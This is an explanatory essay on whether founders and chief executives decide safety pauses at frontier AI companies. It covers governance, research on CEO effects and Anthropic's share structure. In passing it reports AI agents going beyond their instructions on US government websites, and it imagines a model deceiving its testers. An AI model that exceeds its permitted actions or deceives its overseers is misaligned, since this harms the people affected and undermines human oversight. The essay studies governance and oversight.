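# Who decides a pause at a frontier AI company: the power of founders and chief executives

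## What it would mean for one person to decide a pause

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It trains a model for weeks or months on very large clusters of computer chips, tests it, often uses it internally, and then releases it to customers. A pause is a decision to delay or stop a model's training, internal use or release for safety reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in the second half of 2026.

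Most frontier AI companies have a founder or chief executive with unusual power, and people who argue publicly about pausing often assume that this person decides whether to pause. If so, anyone forecasting a pause should study what that person believes about the danger and how much risk they will accept. Otherwise, boards, written safety rules, investors and rival companies deserve more attention.

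A pause at one company is also much smaller than a halt to the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he also listed the steps his company, Anthropic, had taken to slow itself. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The companies and their leaders

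"Leader" below means the founder or chief executive with the most power over a company's decisions. In early December 2026 the main companies and people were these:

- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, a co-founder, is chief executive, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, named Sam Altman as chief executive on 1 December. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, signed the company's latest statement on superintelligence, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, alongside him.
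- Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs it and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.
- Meta has Mark Zuckerberg as founder and chief executive, with Alexandr Wang under him as chief AI officer, according to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, is now the AI unit of his rocket company SpaceX. Its place on this list is the least secure: a headline on the page of The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* describes the unit as having turned itself into an AI cloud firm.

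The Google entry would have been different in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was still its chief executive. On 5 August he became chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, would take over as senior vice president. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, pointed out that Kavukcuoglu did not get a stand-alone chief executive's title. He was still in charge on 30 November, when the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026), in *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？*, reported on an interview with him.

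Observers disagree about how much the change mattered. *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (Peers) says it meant little, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. Employees told Fortune (2026) that it moved power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Either way, Kavukcuoglu has a superior who can overrule him with an instruction, whereas Amodei and Altman answer only to boards. Pichai would therefore probably be the one to make a decision as costly as a pause at Google.

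### Kinds of pause

A company can decline to start a training run. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) from November to January. Outsiders cannot see a run that has not begun, and they learned of this delay because Amodei wrote about it.

Stopping a run that is already under way is a different decision, since the company has spent part of the money and has a half-trained model. OpenAI halted training of its latest models in late September 2026, hours after disclosing that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It was the second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The first followed the disclosure in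 July of a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. By 18 August, OpenAI had given details of a two-week training pause (Kahn 2026), and the public again depended on the company's own account.

A withheld release leaves more of a trace. Customers notice that no model has arrived, but they cannot tell from that alone whether the company has paused for safety or missed a deadline. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, it gave safety and security as the reason (Eadicicco, 2026). The reasons for other delays are less clear. By mid-November 2024, Anthropic had removed the mention of its expected Opus 3.5 model from its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision, and Amodei would not commit to a date, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison (2024) quoted. In the summer of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Nolan listed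 the delay among the company's troubles and did not suggest that Google was being careful.

The hardest kind of pause to observe is a restriction on internal use. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Customers might never know whether a company kept such a rule. Its staff would know, and so might embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators.

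So the public record of pauses is skewed towards those that companies chose to announce, often after an incident already in the news, and usually with the leader's explanation. If safety staff asked for a pause and the leader refused, there may be no record of it.

### Boards, owners and public benefit corporations

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board would therefore be unlikely to lose in court for backing or refusing a pause.

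A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to choose most of the directors. Some founders have this control because their shares carry extra votes. If the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, the directors who could dismiss him keep their seats only as long as he wants them to.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. In Delaware, its directors must balance the owners' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and that public benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form helps protect directors who order a pause that costs the company money, but it does not require them to order one, and members of the public cannot sue if they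 never do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports a view among legal scholars that the form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies when they consider interests other than the owners'.

Directors who disagree with a leader's decision can overrule it or dismiss the leader. If they overrule it, they vote on whether the training run goes ahead, and the chief executive stays in office and carries out an order he opposed. To do this, they have to hear of the decision early enough and understand it well enough to substitute their own. Dismissal changes who makes the next decision, but the current one stands until a successor changes it. It also puts far more at risk, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023 when it fired Altman and took him back within days. A board can therefore have a clear right to dismiss its chief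 executive and still have no practical way to change one decision about one model. But a leader who fears dismissal may give way before anyone calls a vote.

An override, as used below, is any case in which a board, co-founders, staff or investors cause a decision to go against the leader's wishes, whether or not the board votes.

### The replacement test

Suppose a company has just found that its newest model deceives the people who test it, and its leader has to decide whether to pause. The decision depends on the leader if another plausible leader would decide differently with the same evidence, money, rivals, staff and rules. Otherwise, the leader is only announcing what the company would have done anyway.

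Since nobody can predict such decisions with certainty, the comparison is really between two probabilities:

P(pause | leader A, evidence, company) − P(pause | leader B, evidence, company)

If, for illustration, the chance of a pause were 70% under one leader and 20% under another, the choice of leader would change the chance by 50 percentage points. If the chances were 70% and 65%, the choice would hardly matter. The same test applies to a leader who wants a pause that others resist and to one who blocks a pause that others want.

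A plausible replacement is someone who could have got the job, such as a co-founder, a deputy or an outside candidate the board would consider. Replacing Altman with a campaigner who wants to ban AI would make an enormous difference, but we would learn nothing about OpenAI from it. The test can also mislead if every plausible candidate thinks alike. It will then show that the leader hardly matters, even though the candidates' shared beliefs may be deciding everything, in which case the people who choose the leaders had already shaped the decision.

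Changes of leader seldom provide a clean test of whether one person decides a pause. Google DeepMind's change in August 2026 comes close in form, but Pichai oversaw the laboratory throughout, Kavukcuoglu may already have been running it, and the models changed in the following months. Any difference in Google's caution before and after could therefore have several causes.

For the leader to make the difference, three conditions must hold together.

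1. The leader has room to choose.
2. The leader's views drive the choice.
3. Nobody reverses it in time.

A person has no real choice when the law, a binding contract or a shortage of money leaves only one option. The same may be true after a public scandal. Perhaps any chief executive of OpenAI would have stopped training after the Hugging Face attack, with lawmakers and the press watching. If so, we can learn little about Altman from the halt. Outsiders can easily miss such pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, remarks that Anthropic is sometimes forced into both right and wrong choices in ways that are not obvious.

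A leader with wide discretion over a pause may still not be the one whose views determine the decision. Some leaders hand the question to a safety team and approve what it recommends. Sometimes the evidence is so strong that a cautious leader and a bold one would both pause. A leader's attitude to risk matters most when the evidence is ambiguous.

The words "in time" are there because the periods are short. OpenAI's summer halt lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's waiting rule covers 14 days, so a board that meets every few months could miss either. A pause is also easier to overturn than a refusal to pause. Somebody might end a pause on any day it lasts, and directors can order a delayed run to start, but a refusal has to hold only until the model has been trained or released. Directors cannot recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on other people's computers.

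### Two opposing expectations

A leader who is free to speed up AI development may not be free to slow it down, because rivals punish the two choices differently. The popular view is that founders rule these companies, and Landymore mocked Altman for worrying that AI is moving too fast as if he could do nothing about it. Leaders do control the budgets, and training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether they are willing to hold a model back. Leaders also commit their companies to enormous projects on personal judgment. In one example of a leader speeding up, Witman recounts that a 44-minute phone call and a memo from Wang led Meta to bet more than $100 billion, although its finance chief warned that failure would be very bad financially.

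The other expectation is that competition, investors, staff and governments leave any leader little choice. Amodei's statements support this too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and in November he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader who believes his company could lose its lead through a short delay has a strong reason to avoid one, whatever his private fears.

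Investors and suppliers also exert pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to drop their social commitments because directors fear a takeover or believe that the law obliges them to maximise profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that at AI companies the pressure comes less from ordinary shareholders than from "superstakeholders", the suppliers and employees whom the company cannot do without and who also own a share of its future profits. On this account, Microsoft and the staff brought Altman back in 2023 because they had both the means and a financial motive. The episode does not fit either expectation well, because outside pressure defeated the board and restored the leader.

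Staff may put other concerns ahead of profit. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers hold more power than chief executives because so few people can extend the best models' capabilities. Researchers have opposed military contracts and pressed executives to create oversight bodies, but the commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. Companies also face conflicting pressure from government. In September 2026 lawmakers were pressing them to slow down, while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

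Much of the testimony on both sides comes from people with a stake in the question. A chief executive who says that competition leaves him no choice is excusing his decision to continue, and one who stresses responsible choices is promoting his company. Companies' behaviour is better evidence. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic held back models while Google, by 财联社's count, released four versions of Gemini in about 50 days, so competition did not force every company into the same choice. But the replacement test requires changing the leader while keeping the company the same, and here the companies also differed, since Google was trying to recover lost ground and Anthropic was ahead.

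## How much chief executives change what companies do

Management researchers have tried to separate a leader's influence from the company's by following hundreds of companies through changes of chief executive over decades. Most of this research measures profit, and none of it measures pauses at AI companies, but it is the best available evidence on how much a change of leader usually matters.

### From a leader's background to a company's choice

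In the 1970s, the leading theories of organisations attributed little influence to managers. Some theorists held that companies are too inert, and too constrained by their surroundings, for a manager to change them much. Others explained strategy by the economics of the industry. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, argued that the backgrounds of top managers partly predict a company's choices and results. Their theory, now called upper echelons theory, starts from the observation that a strategic situation contains more information than anyone can absorb. Managers therefore act on a simplified picture of it, and each simplifies differently.

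The theory divides this into steps. Suppose a safety team has tested a new model in several hundred trials, and the model misled its testers in nine.

1. The leader attends to only part of what is going on. A former researcher may read the transcripts of the nine trials, while a former investor spends the week on a funding round and hears about them in a meeting.
2. Of the things that reach the leader, only some register. One leader remembers the nine deceptions and another the hundreds of clean trials.
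3. The leader interprets what has registered, perhaps as an early sign of something worse, or perhaps as a quirk of the test.
4. The leader chooses. By now a delay looks prudent to one person and pointless to another, although both received the same report.

Executives' experience and values affect every step of a decision, and should matter more under pressure. Hambrick, Finkelstein and Mooney argued in 2005 that executives with very demanding jobs take more mental shortcuts, so their decisions more closely reflect their own dispositions. Dessein and Santos reached a similar conclusion about complexity in *Managerial Style and Attention*. In their theory, managers in complex environments focus their limited attention on what they already know best, so small differences in expertise can lead their companies to behave very differently. Both arguments should apply to frontier AI companies,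 which are among the most complex and hurried settings in business.

Hambrick and Mason expected the characteristics of the whole top team to predict a company's choices better than those of the chief executive alone, because chief executives share decisions with their deputies. In the example above, whoever summarized the trials had filtered the evidence before the leader saw it.

Testing the theory directly would require knowing what executives believe and value, but few of them agree to take psychological tests for research. Researchers therefore rely on public records of traits such as age, career and education, which do predict some behaviour. In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar found that executives from earlier generations were on average more conservative, and that those with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies.

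Demographic facts about executives leave out most of what someone forecasting a pause would want to know. Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg have birth years between 1983 and 1985, so age cannot explain any difference in how they treat a dangerous model. Hambrick himself called demographic facts "exceedingly limited, imprecise and noisy surrogates" for psychology, as quoted in *Managerial Discretion: Exploring the Black Box of Demographic Research*. The same paper also points to weak evidence for the theory's claim that background shapes what executives notice. The theory relied on a 1958 study in which executives noticed mainly what concerned their own departments, and later attempts to repeat that study found little support for its finding. So a correlation between, say, a technical degree and cautious decisions would not show that the degree changed what the executive noticed.

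*Social, Behavioral, and Cognitive Influences on Upper Echelons During Strategy Process* (Bromiley and Rau, 2016) reviewed 149 articles from about ten years and found rapid growth in work on chief executives' personalities, including overconfidence and narcissism. It found much less work on how executives think, the part of the theory most relevant to how a leader would interpret ambiguous evidence of danger.

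### Room to choose

A leader's beliefs can affect a company only as far as the leader has room to act on them. In 1987 Hambrick and Finkelstein called this room managerial discretion, the range of actions open to a manager in a given situation. They meant the idea to settle a dispute over whether managers are decisive or powerless, since either could be true of a particular company. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker's 2015 review of the research that followed, *Managerial Discretion*, sets out the original model's three sources of discretion: the environment, the organisation and the person.

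Managers have more latitude in industries where the market is growing, demand is volatile and competitors' products differ widely. They have less where a few companies dominate, regulation is heavy, or suppliers, customers or rivals are powerful. Frontier AI has features of both. The market is growing very fast, and nobody has settled what the product should be. But only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and they buy chips and computing capacity from a handful of suppliers.

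How much contracts for computing capacity constrain a company's leader depends on the kind of pause. A company that has reserved chips for years usually has to pay for them whether or not it trains a model. During a halt in training, it can use the idle chips to serve customers with its existing models. If it holds back a finished model, it loses revenue that it may have counted on to pay for the chips. The contracts should therefore constrain a decision to withhold a model more than a decision to delay training for a short time.

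Rivals limit a leader's choice most when they are close behind, and investors matter most when a company needs new money soon. A leader who must raise several billion dollars next quarter has to explain a pause to people who can decline to invest. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue. A pause would still hurt them, but they depend less on new investors who could quickly punish it.

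A company's size, age and established routines reduce its chief executive's discretion, as do powerful employees who benefit from the way things are. Heavy spending on plant and equipment also ties a company to its present course. Spare cash and talent that can move to other work give the chief executive more options. Wangrow and colleagues cite Google as a company with both plentiful resources and a bureaucracy that limits its executives. A 1972 study by the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor found that managers made less difference in established companies than in new or recently merged ones. On this evidence, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI should have more discretion than Pichai has at Google, although AI companies' spending on data centres reduces it.

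The third source of discretion is the individual manager. How much discretion they have depends partly on whether they tolerate ambiguity, can handle complexity, have a base of support and feel attached to the status quo. It also depends on their locus of control, the degree to which they believe that events follow from their own actions. A 1982 study found that chief executives who believed this more strongly pursued more innovation, took greater risks and were more willing to depart from what competitors did. The same trait could affect a pause. A leader convinced that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway may never consider stopping, even if the board and investors would allow it and the company could afford it.

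The replacement test is complicated by the fact that two people in the same job at the same company can have different amounts of discretion, because each will see different options. An outsider therefore cannot measure a leader's discretion separately from the leader's beliefs. Evidence is also thinnest on these individual differences. Wangrow and colleagues found that most studies measured discretion by industry and paid much less attention to the organisation or the manager.

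### How researchers calculate the CEO effect

The CEO effect is the share of the differences in companies' results that statistics attribute to who is chief executive. Researchers collect, for example, the profits of a thousand companies over twenty years and record who ran each company in each year. They then treat each yearly result as a sum:

result = overall average + year + industry + company + chief executive + unexplained remainder

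The year term covers booms and recessions, the industry term covers differences in profitability between industries, and the company term covers a company's lasting strengths or weaknesses. The chief executive term covers whatever consistently distinguishes the years under one chief executive from other years at the same company.

The usual method adds these terms in that order and records after each step how much of the variance the model explains. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean, and the explained share has the name R². The CEO effect is the last increase:

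CEO effect = R²(year, industry, company, chief executive) − R²(year, industry, company)

In one typical American sample, Crossland and Hambrick attributed 4% of the variance in return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the company owns) to the year, 12% to the industry, 19% to the company and 13% to the chief executive, leaving 52% unexplained. The split between company and chief executive depends heavily on which is entered into the analysis first, because their effects overlap. The usual order enters the company first and so attributes any shared variance to it. When Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, entered the chief executive first in a later sample, the CEO effect was 52.8%, compared with 18.0% in the usual order.

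Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, applied the method to American companies from 1950 to 2009. Their sample contained 18,467 yearly results from 1,015 companies in 30 industries, with 2,732 chief executives. They used both the step-by-step method, a form of analysis of variance, and multilevel modelling, which accounts for the grouping of years by chief executive, chief executives by company and companies by industry. The table gives the CEO effect for three measures of success.

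| Measure | Method | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of sales | Step by step | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| | Multilevel | 8.6% | 20.3% | 26.4% |
| Profit as a share of assets | Step by step | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| | Multilevel | 13.8% | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Market value relative to book value | Step by step | 7.4% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| | Multilevel | 14.4% | 19.3% | 22.4% |

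The CEO effect rose on every measure. Over the same period, the share of the variance in profit on sales explained by industry fell from 38.7% to 3.7% by the step-by-step method. Quigley and Hambrick suggested that shareholders had begun to demand bolder action, that competition had sped up and that chief executives had more strategies to choose from. They did not test these explanations, but if the explanations are right, the CEO effect should be unusually large in a fast-moving industry with many possible strategies, such as frontier AI.

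A share of variance can sound smaller than it is. If chief executives explain 16% of the variance in results, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of their contributions is 0.4 times that of all results, because 0.4 is the square root of 0.16. If companies' profit margins had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, replacing an average chief executive with one who is one standard deviation better would add about four points.

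### Chance and short tenures

Chief executives in the Quigley and Hambrick sample appear for only five or six years on average. Markus Fitza, then at Texas A&M University, argued in 2014 that over such short periods the method counts luck as an effect of leadership.

To illustrate the problem, suppose that a company's yearly profit depends only on the throw of a die. Two chief executives serve for two years each. The die gives 6 and 4 in the first one's years, and 3 and 1 in the second one's. Profit averages 3.5 over the four years, 5 under the first chief executive and 2 under the second. The squared distances of the four results from 3.5 add up to 13. If each year's profit had equalled the average for that year's chief executive, they would have added up to 9. The method therefore attributes 9/13, or 69%, of the variance to the chief executives, even though they had no effect on profit.

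These throws were unusually kind to the first chief executive, but the problem does not go away on average. When results are pure chance, the expected CEO effect within one company is

(number of chief executives − 1) ÷ (number of years − 1)

Even if a company's results varied from year to year only by luck, differences between its chief executives would appear to explain some of the variation. With two chief executives in four years, that share would be a third on average. With two in twenty years, it falls to about 5%, because lucky and unlucky years have time to even out. With four in twenty years, it is about 16%.

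Carrier Management (2015) reported that Fitza ran a similar test on real companies, the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012. He found a CEO effect of 17.7% in their actual results. He then replaced the results with random numbers, keeping the companies, industries and chief executives the same, and repeated this a hundred times. The random data should have shown no effect, but the average was 13.3%, three quarters of the figure for the real data. He concluded that the part of the effect clearly distinguishable from chance was only 3.9% to 5.0%.

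Quigley and Graffin rebuilt Fitza's test with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Their random data gave a CEO effect of 11.0%. The formula above gives almost the same figure, since the sample has 2,228 more chief executives than companies, and 2,228 divided by 20,347 is 10.95%. Fitza had therefore found a real flaw in the method.

The dispute is over how much to subtract for chance. All the variation in the random data is noise, but much of the variation in the real data is not, so chance should inflate the real figure by less. Quigley and Graffin first used adjusted R², which deducts what extra terms would explain by chance. It reduced the CEO effect from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data and from 11.0% to zero in the random data. They then used multilevel modelling, which estimates how much chief executives' true contributions vary after allowing for the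 chance differences expected between averages over a few years. This method gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

Their reply works for luck that changes from year to year, like the die, but is weaker for luck that lasts for a chief executive's whole tenure. A new chief executive may inherit a successful product or, in their example, arrive at General Motors just before the recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin conceded that they had not dealt with such cases, but thought that luck would hide good or bad leadership about as often as it was mistaken for it, and so would cancel out over many chief executives. That would be true of an average, but the CEO effect is a variance, and luck unrelated to leadership increases a variance whether the luck is good or bad.

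Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method is used. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, later built a multilevel model that allows for good and bad years carrying over into the next. They concluded that Fitza's conclusion was too strong, and that some much larger estimates published in the meantime were spurious. Their position, that chief executives affect profits by an amount nobody has established, seems the most defensible.

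These estimates are also hard for forecasters to use because they all describe data that the researchers already had. In *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the chief executive helps to predict results that a model was not trained on. They tried close to a hundred models on data covering 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Information about the chief executive added little to the accuracy of the predictions. In *Contextualized CEO Effect*, however, neural networks could predict 3.54 percentage points more of the variance when given written biographies of chief executives and descriptions of their companies. Leaders may well matter in ways that are hard to see in advance, and it seems to help to read about the particular person in the particular company instead of relying on a few coded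 facts.

### Choices instead of profits

Profit depends on much more than any one decision. A chief executive can choose well and still lose money because a customer goes bankrupt, so several studies have looked at what companies do rather than at their profits.

Bertrand and Schoar followed top managers who moved from one company to another. If a manager borrowed heavily at the first company and the second began to borrow heavily once he arrived, he probably contributed to the change. Bertrand and Schoar found that individual managers explained a significant part of the differences in companies' investment, finance and organisation, and that managers had recognisable styles. But a board that already wants to borrow more may appoint someone known for borrowing, in which case the new manager's style reflects what the board wanted. Similarly, if an AI company appointed a cautious chief executive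 after a scandal and then slowed down, it would be unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the chief executive and how much to the board.

Managers also appear to influence how much risk a company runs. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo found consistent differences between managers in how strongly their companies' fortunes follow the market as a whole. Part of the difference came from managers' strategies, such as a preference for cautious finance. Executives who started their first job in a recession also differed from others. The effects were stronger in smaller firms and in firms without an independent board, where managers have more influence. These findings concern financial risk, which a company's owners can spread across other investments. A leader's willingness to risk a catastrophe could be quite different.

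Corporate social responsibility may be the closest match to a pause in this research. It means what a company does for employees, communities or the environment beyond what the law requires. Like a pause, it is voluntary and often costs money. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, estimated that chief executives explain about 30% of the variance in companies' social responsibility ratings. The figure was similar across categories such as human rights and the environment, but larger for responsible acts than for irresponsible ones.

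Wernicke and colleagues got the 30% figure using a technique called "CEO in context", which tends to produce large effects because it compares chief executives with their predecessors. They illustrate it with a company that scores 5, 10 and 12 under three successive leaders. Traditional methods compare the second leader with the company's average of 9 and credit her with 1 point, while the newer technique compares her with the first leader and credits her with 5. When Hambrick and Quigley introduced the technique in 2014, they got 38.5% for return on assets, so the 30% does not show that leaders have more influence over voluntary acts than over profits. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, also found a high CEO effect on profits in a much larger sample, but it fell markedly once they used adjusted R².

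### Sudden deaths and hospital stays

Most changes of chief executive happen for a reason, such as poor results or the board wanting a new direction, so the company's results might have changed even if the old leader had stayed. Researchers can't remove chief executives at random to measure their effect, but accidents and illness sometimes come close to random removal.

*Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs* (2016) examined how share prices reacted when American chief executives died unexpectedly between 1950 and 2009. The size of the reaction matters more than its direction, since investors may think a company is better off without its leader. If they thought chief executives were interchangeable, the price would hardly move. The reactions grew larger over the period, consistent with Quigley and Hambrick's finding that chief executives' effect on profits had increased.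 Quigley et al. (2021) count the study as evidence that investors see the chief executive as an important influence on a company's share price. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors could be as much in awe of famous executives as anyone else.

Hospital stays avoid that problem, because the researcher can look at the company's accounts. The leader also usually returns before long, so the pairing of company and leader stays intact. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon used such absences at Danish companies in *Do CEOs matter?* (2020). They found significant effects on profitability and investment, but no similar effects when other senior executives were in hospital. This is better evidence of causation than any splitting of variance, and it suggests that the chief executive matters more than the rest of the top team. But it shows what a company loses when its leader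 is away, whereas the replacement test concerns what another leader would have chosen. A company could suffer badly while its chief executive is away even if a successor would make all the same decisions.

Wernicke and colleagues repeated their calculation for changes of chief executive that had nothing to do with the company's own behaviour, and the effect on social responsibility remained about the same. This makes it less likely that boards were simply choosing leaders to carry out policies already decided.

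### From many companies to one pause

No formula converts a CEO effect of 20% into a difference in the probability of a pause, and the figure does not mean that a leader has a 20% chance of getting his way. A chief executive who delays a training run for six weeks against the wishes of everyone around him may have no visible effect on the year's profit. Another may double profits by cutting costs and still pause in exactly the same circumstances as any successor would.

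The studies also average over thousands of ordinary decisions, many of which the chief executive routinely makes or approves. A pause for safety is rare, and boards, governments and staff are likely to take an interest in it, which could leave the leader with less influence than usual. But there are few precedents and the evidence of danger is often ambiguous, and according to upper echelons theory, a leader's own beliefs matter most under these conditions. It isn't possible to tell from the research which effect is stronger.

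The idea of discretion, or how much leeway a chief executive has, carries over best to frontier AI companies. Crossland and Hambrick found a far larger CEO effect in the United States than in Japan, and attributed the gap partly to how much leeway each culture allows individuals. Lieberson and O'Connor found larger effects in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones. Together with the results on independent boards, these findings give some reason to expect an American AI leader with a weak board to matter more than the average chief executive in these samples, but they are not enough to estimate the size of the effect at any one company.

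The calculation would not be possible for some frontier companies, such as Anthropic and Meta, which have each had only one chief executive (Amodei and Zuckerberg). Quigley and Graffin had to leave out every company that had only one chief executive during the period they studied, because they could not separate the leader's effect from the company's.

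## Who can outvote, dismiss or overrule the leader

Legal documents offer evidence of a leader's power even at companies that have had only one chief executive. They set out each person's formal authority, meaning the rights given by a charter, law or written policy. An outsider can use them to work out who could stop a leader from pausing or force the leader to pause, but not whether anyone would try.

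### Reading a charter or a prospectus

A company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, lists its classes of shares and the votes that go with each. A company that sells shares to the public for the first time also publishes a prospectus, which explains the charter in detail. In the United States, the prospectus first appears in a filing called Form S-1. Readers can start with the sections "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock" in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Before each annual meeting, companies already on the stock market publish a proxy statement that lists the votes each director and large shareholder holds.

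Whether a leader can be overruled depends first on who elects the directors, and control of the board is better measured in seats than in votes. Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes than their economic stake would. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Someone with 51% of the votes can usually fill the whole board. But if the charter reserves some seats for one class of shares, 51% of the general vote may win only a minority of the seats.

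A simple majority of the board can normally dismiss the chief executive, so the chief executive's hold on the job depends on whether they can replace the directors before the board acts or soon afterwards. If all the directors stand for election every year, a controlling shareholder can replace the whole board at one meeting. If the board is staggered, with a third of the seats up for election each year, replacing a majority takes two meetings.

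A board with an even number of members, or with an empty seat, can tie. Unless the charter gives somebody a casting vote, a tied motion fails and the chief executive's decision stands. A tied board therefore cannot order a reluctant chief executive to pause training, or order one who has already paused to restart it.

Who can overrule the leader also depends on who can change the company's rules. In Delaware, changing the charter generally requires the board's approval and then a majority of the shareholders' votes, but the charter can require a larger majority or the consent of a particular class of shareholders. Some charters have a sunset clause, which ends special voting rights after a certain date or event. Agreements outside the charter can matter just as much, and companies often keep them private.

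### Anthropic's founders and their single share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of common stock:

- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. Each share has one vote, and all of them together have 49.9% of the general vote.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to Founder LLC, a company that seven of the co-founders own. It has 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues.
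- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic. It elects a majority of the board and has no say in the general vote.
- Class E is for employees other than the co-founders, and carries votes on a few specified matters.
- Class N is mainly for business partners such as Amazon and Google. It has no votes except where the law requires them.

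Class E, F and T shares carry no claim on the company's profits. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the trust fills the other four. So the founders cannot choose the whole board, although they can outvote every other shareholder. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect any election or shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

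The seven are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (president and chair of the board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote the Class F share (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

Dario Amodei is not a controlling shareholder. He owned about 2% of Anthropic in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). Within Founder LLC he has one of seven votes, so any four of the other six voters, who include his sister, can outvote him.

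With seven members, a yes-or-no question can end in deadlock only if someone abstains or a founder has left. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. The Class A holders would then decide, although the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each and could vote those as they liked. Shareholders do not vote on training runs, so a quarrel over a pause would not go directly to Founder LLC, but it would matter when the three directors next came up for election.

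A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). That list does not include dismissal without cause, so a chief executive whom the board replaced over a disagreement about safety might keep his vote on three of the seven seats.

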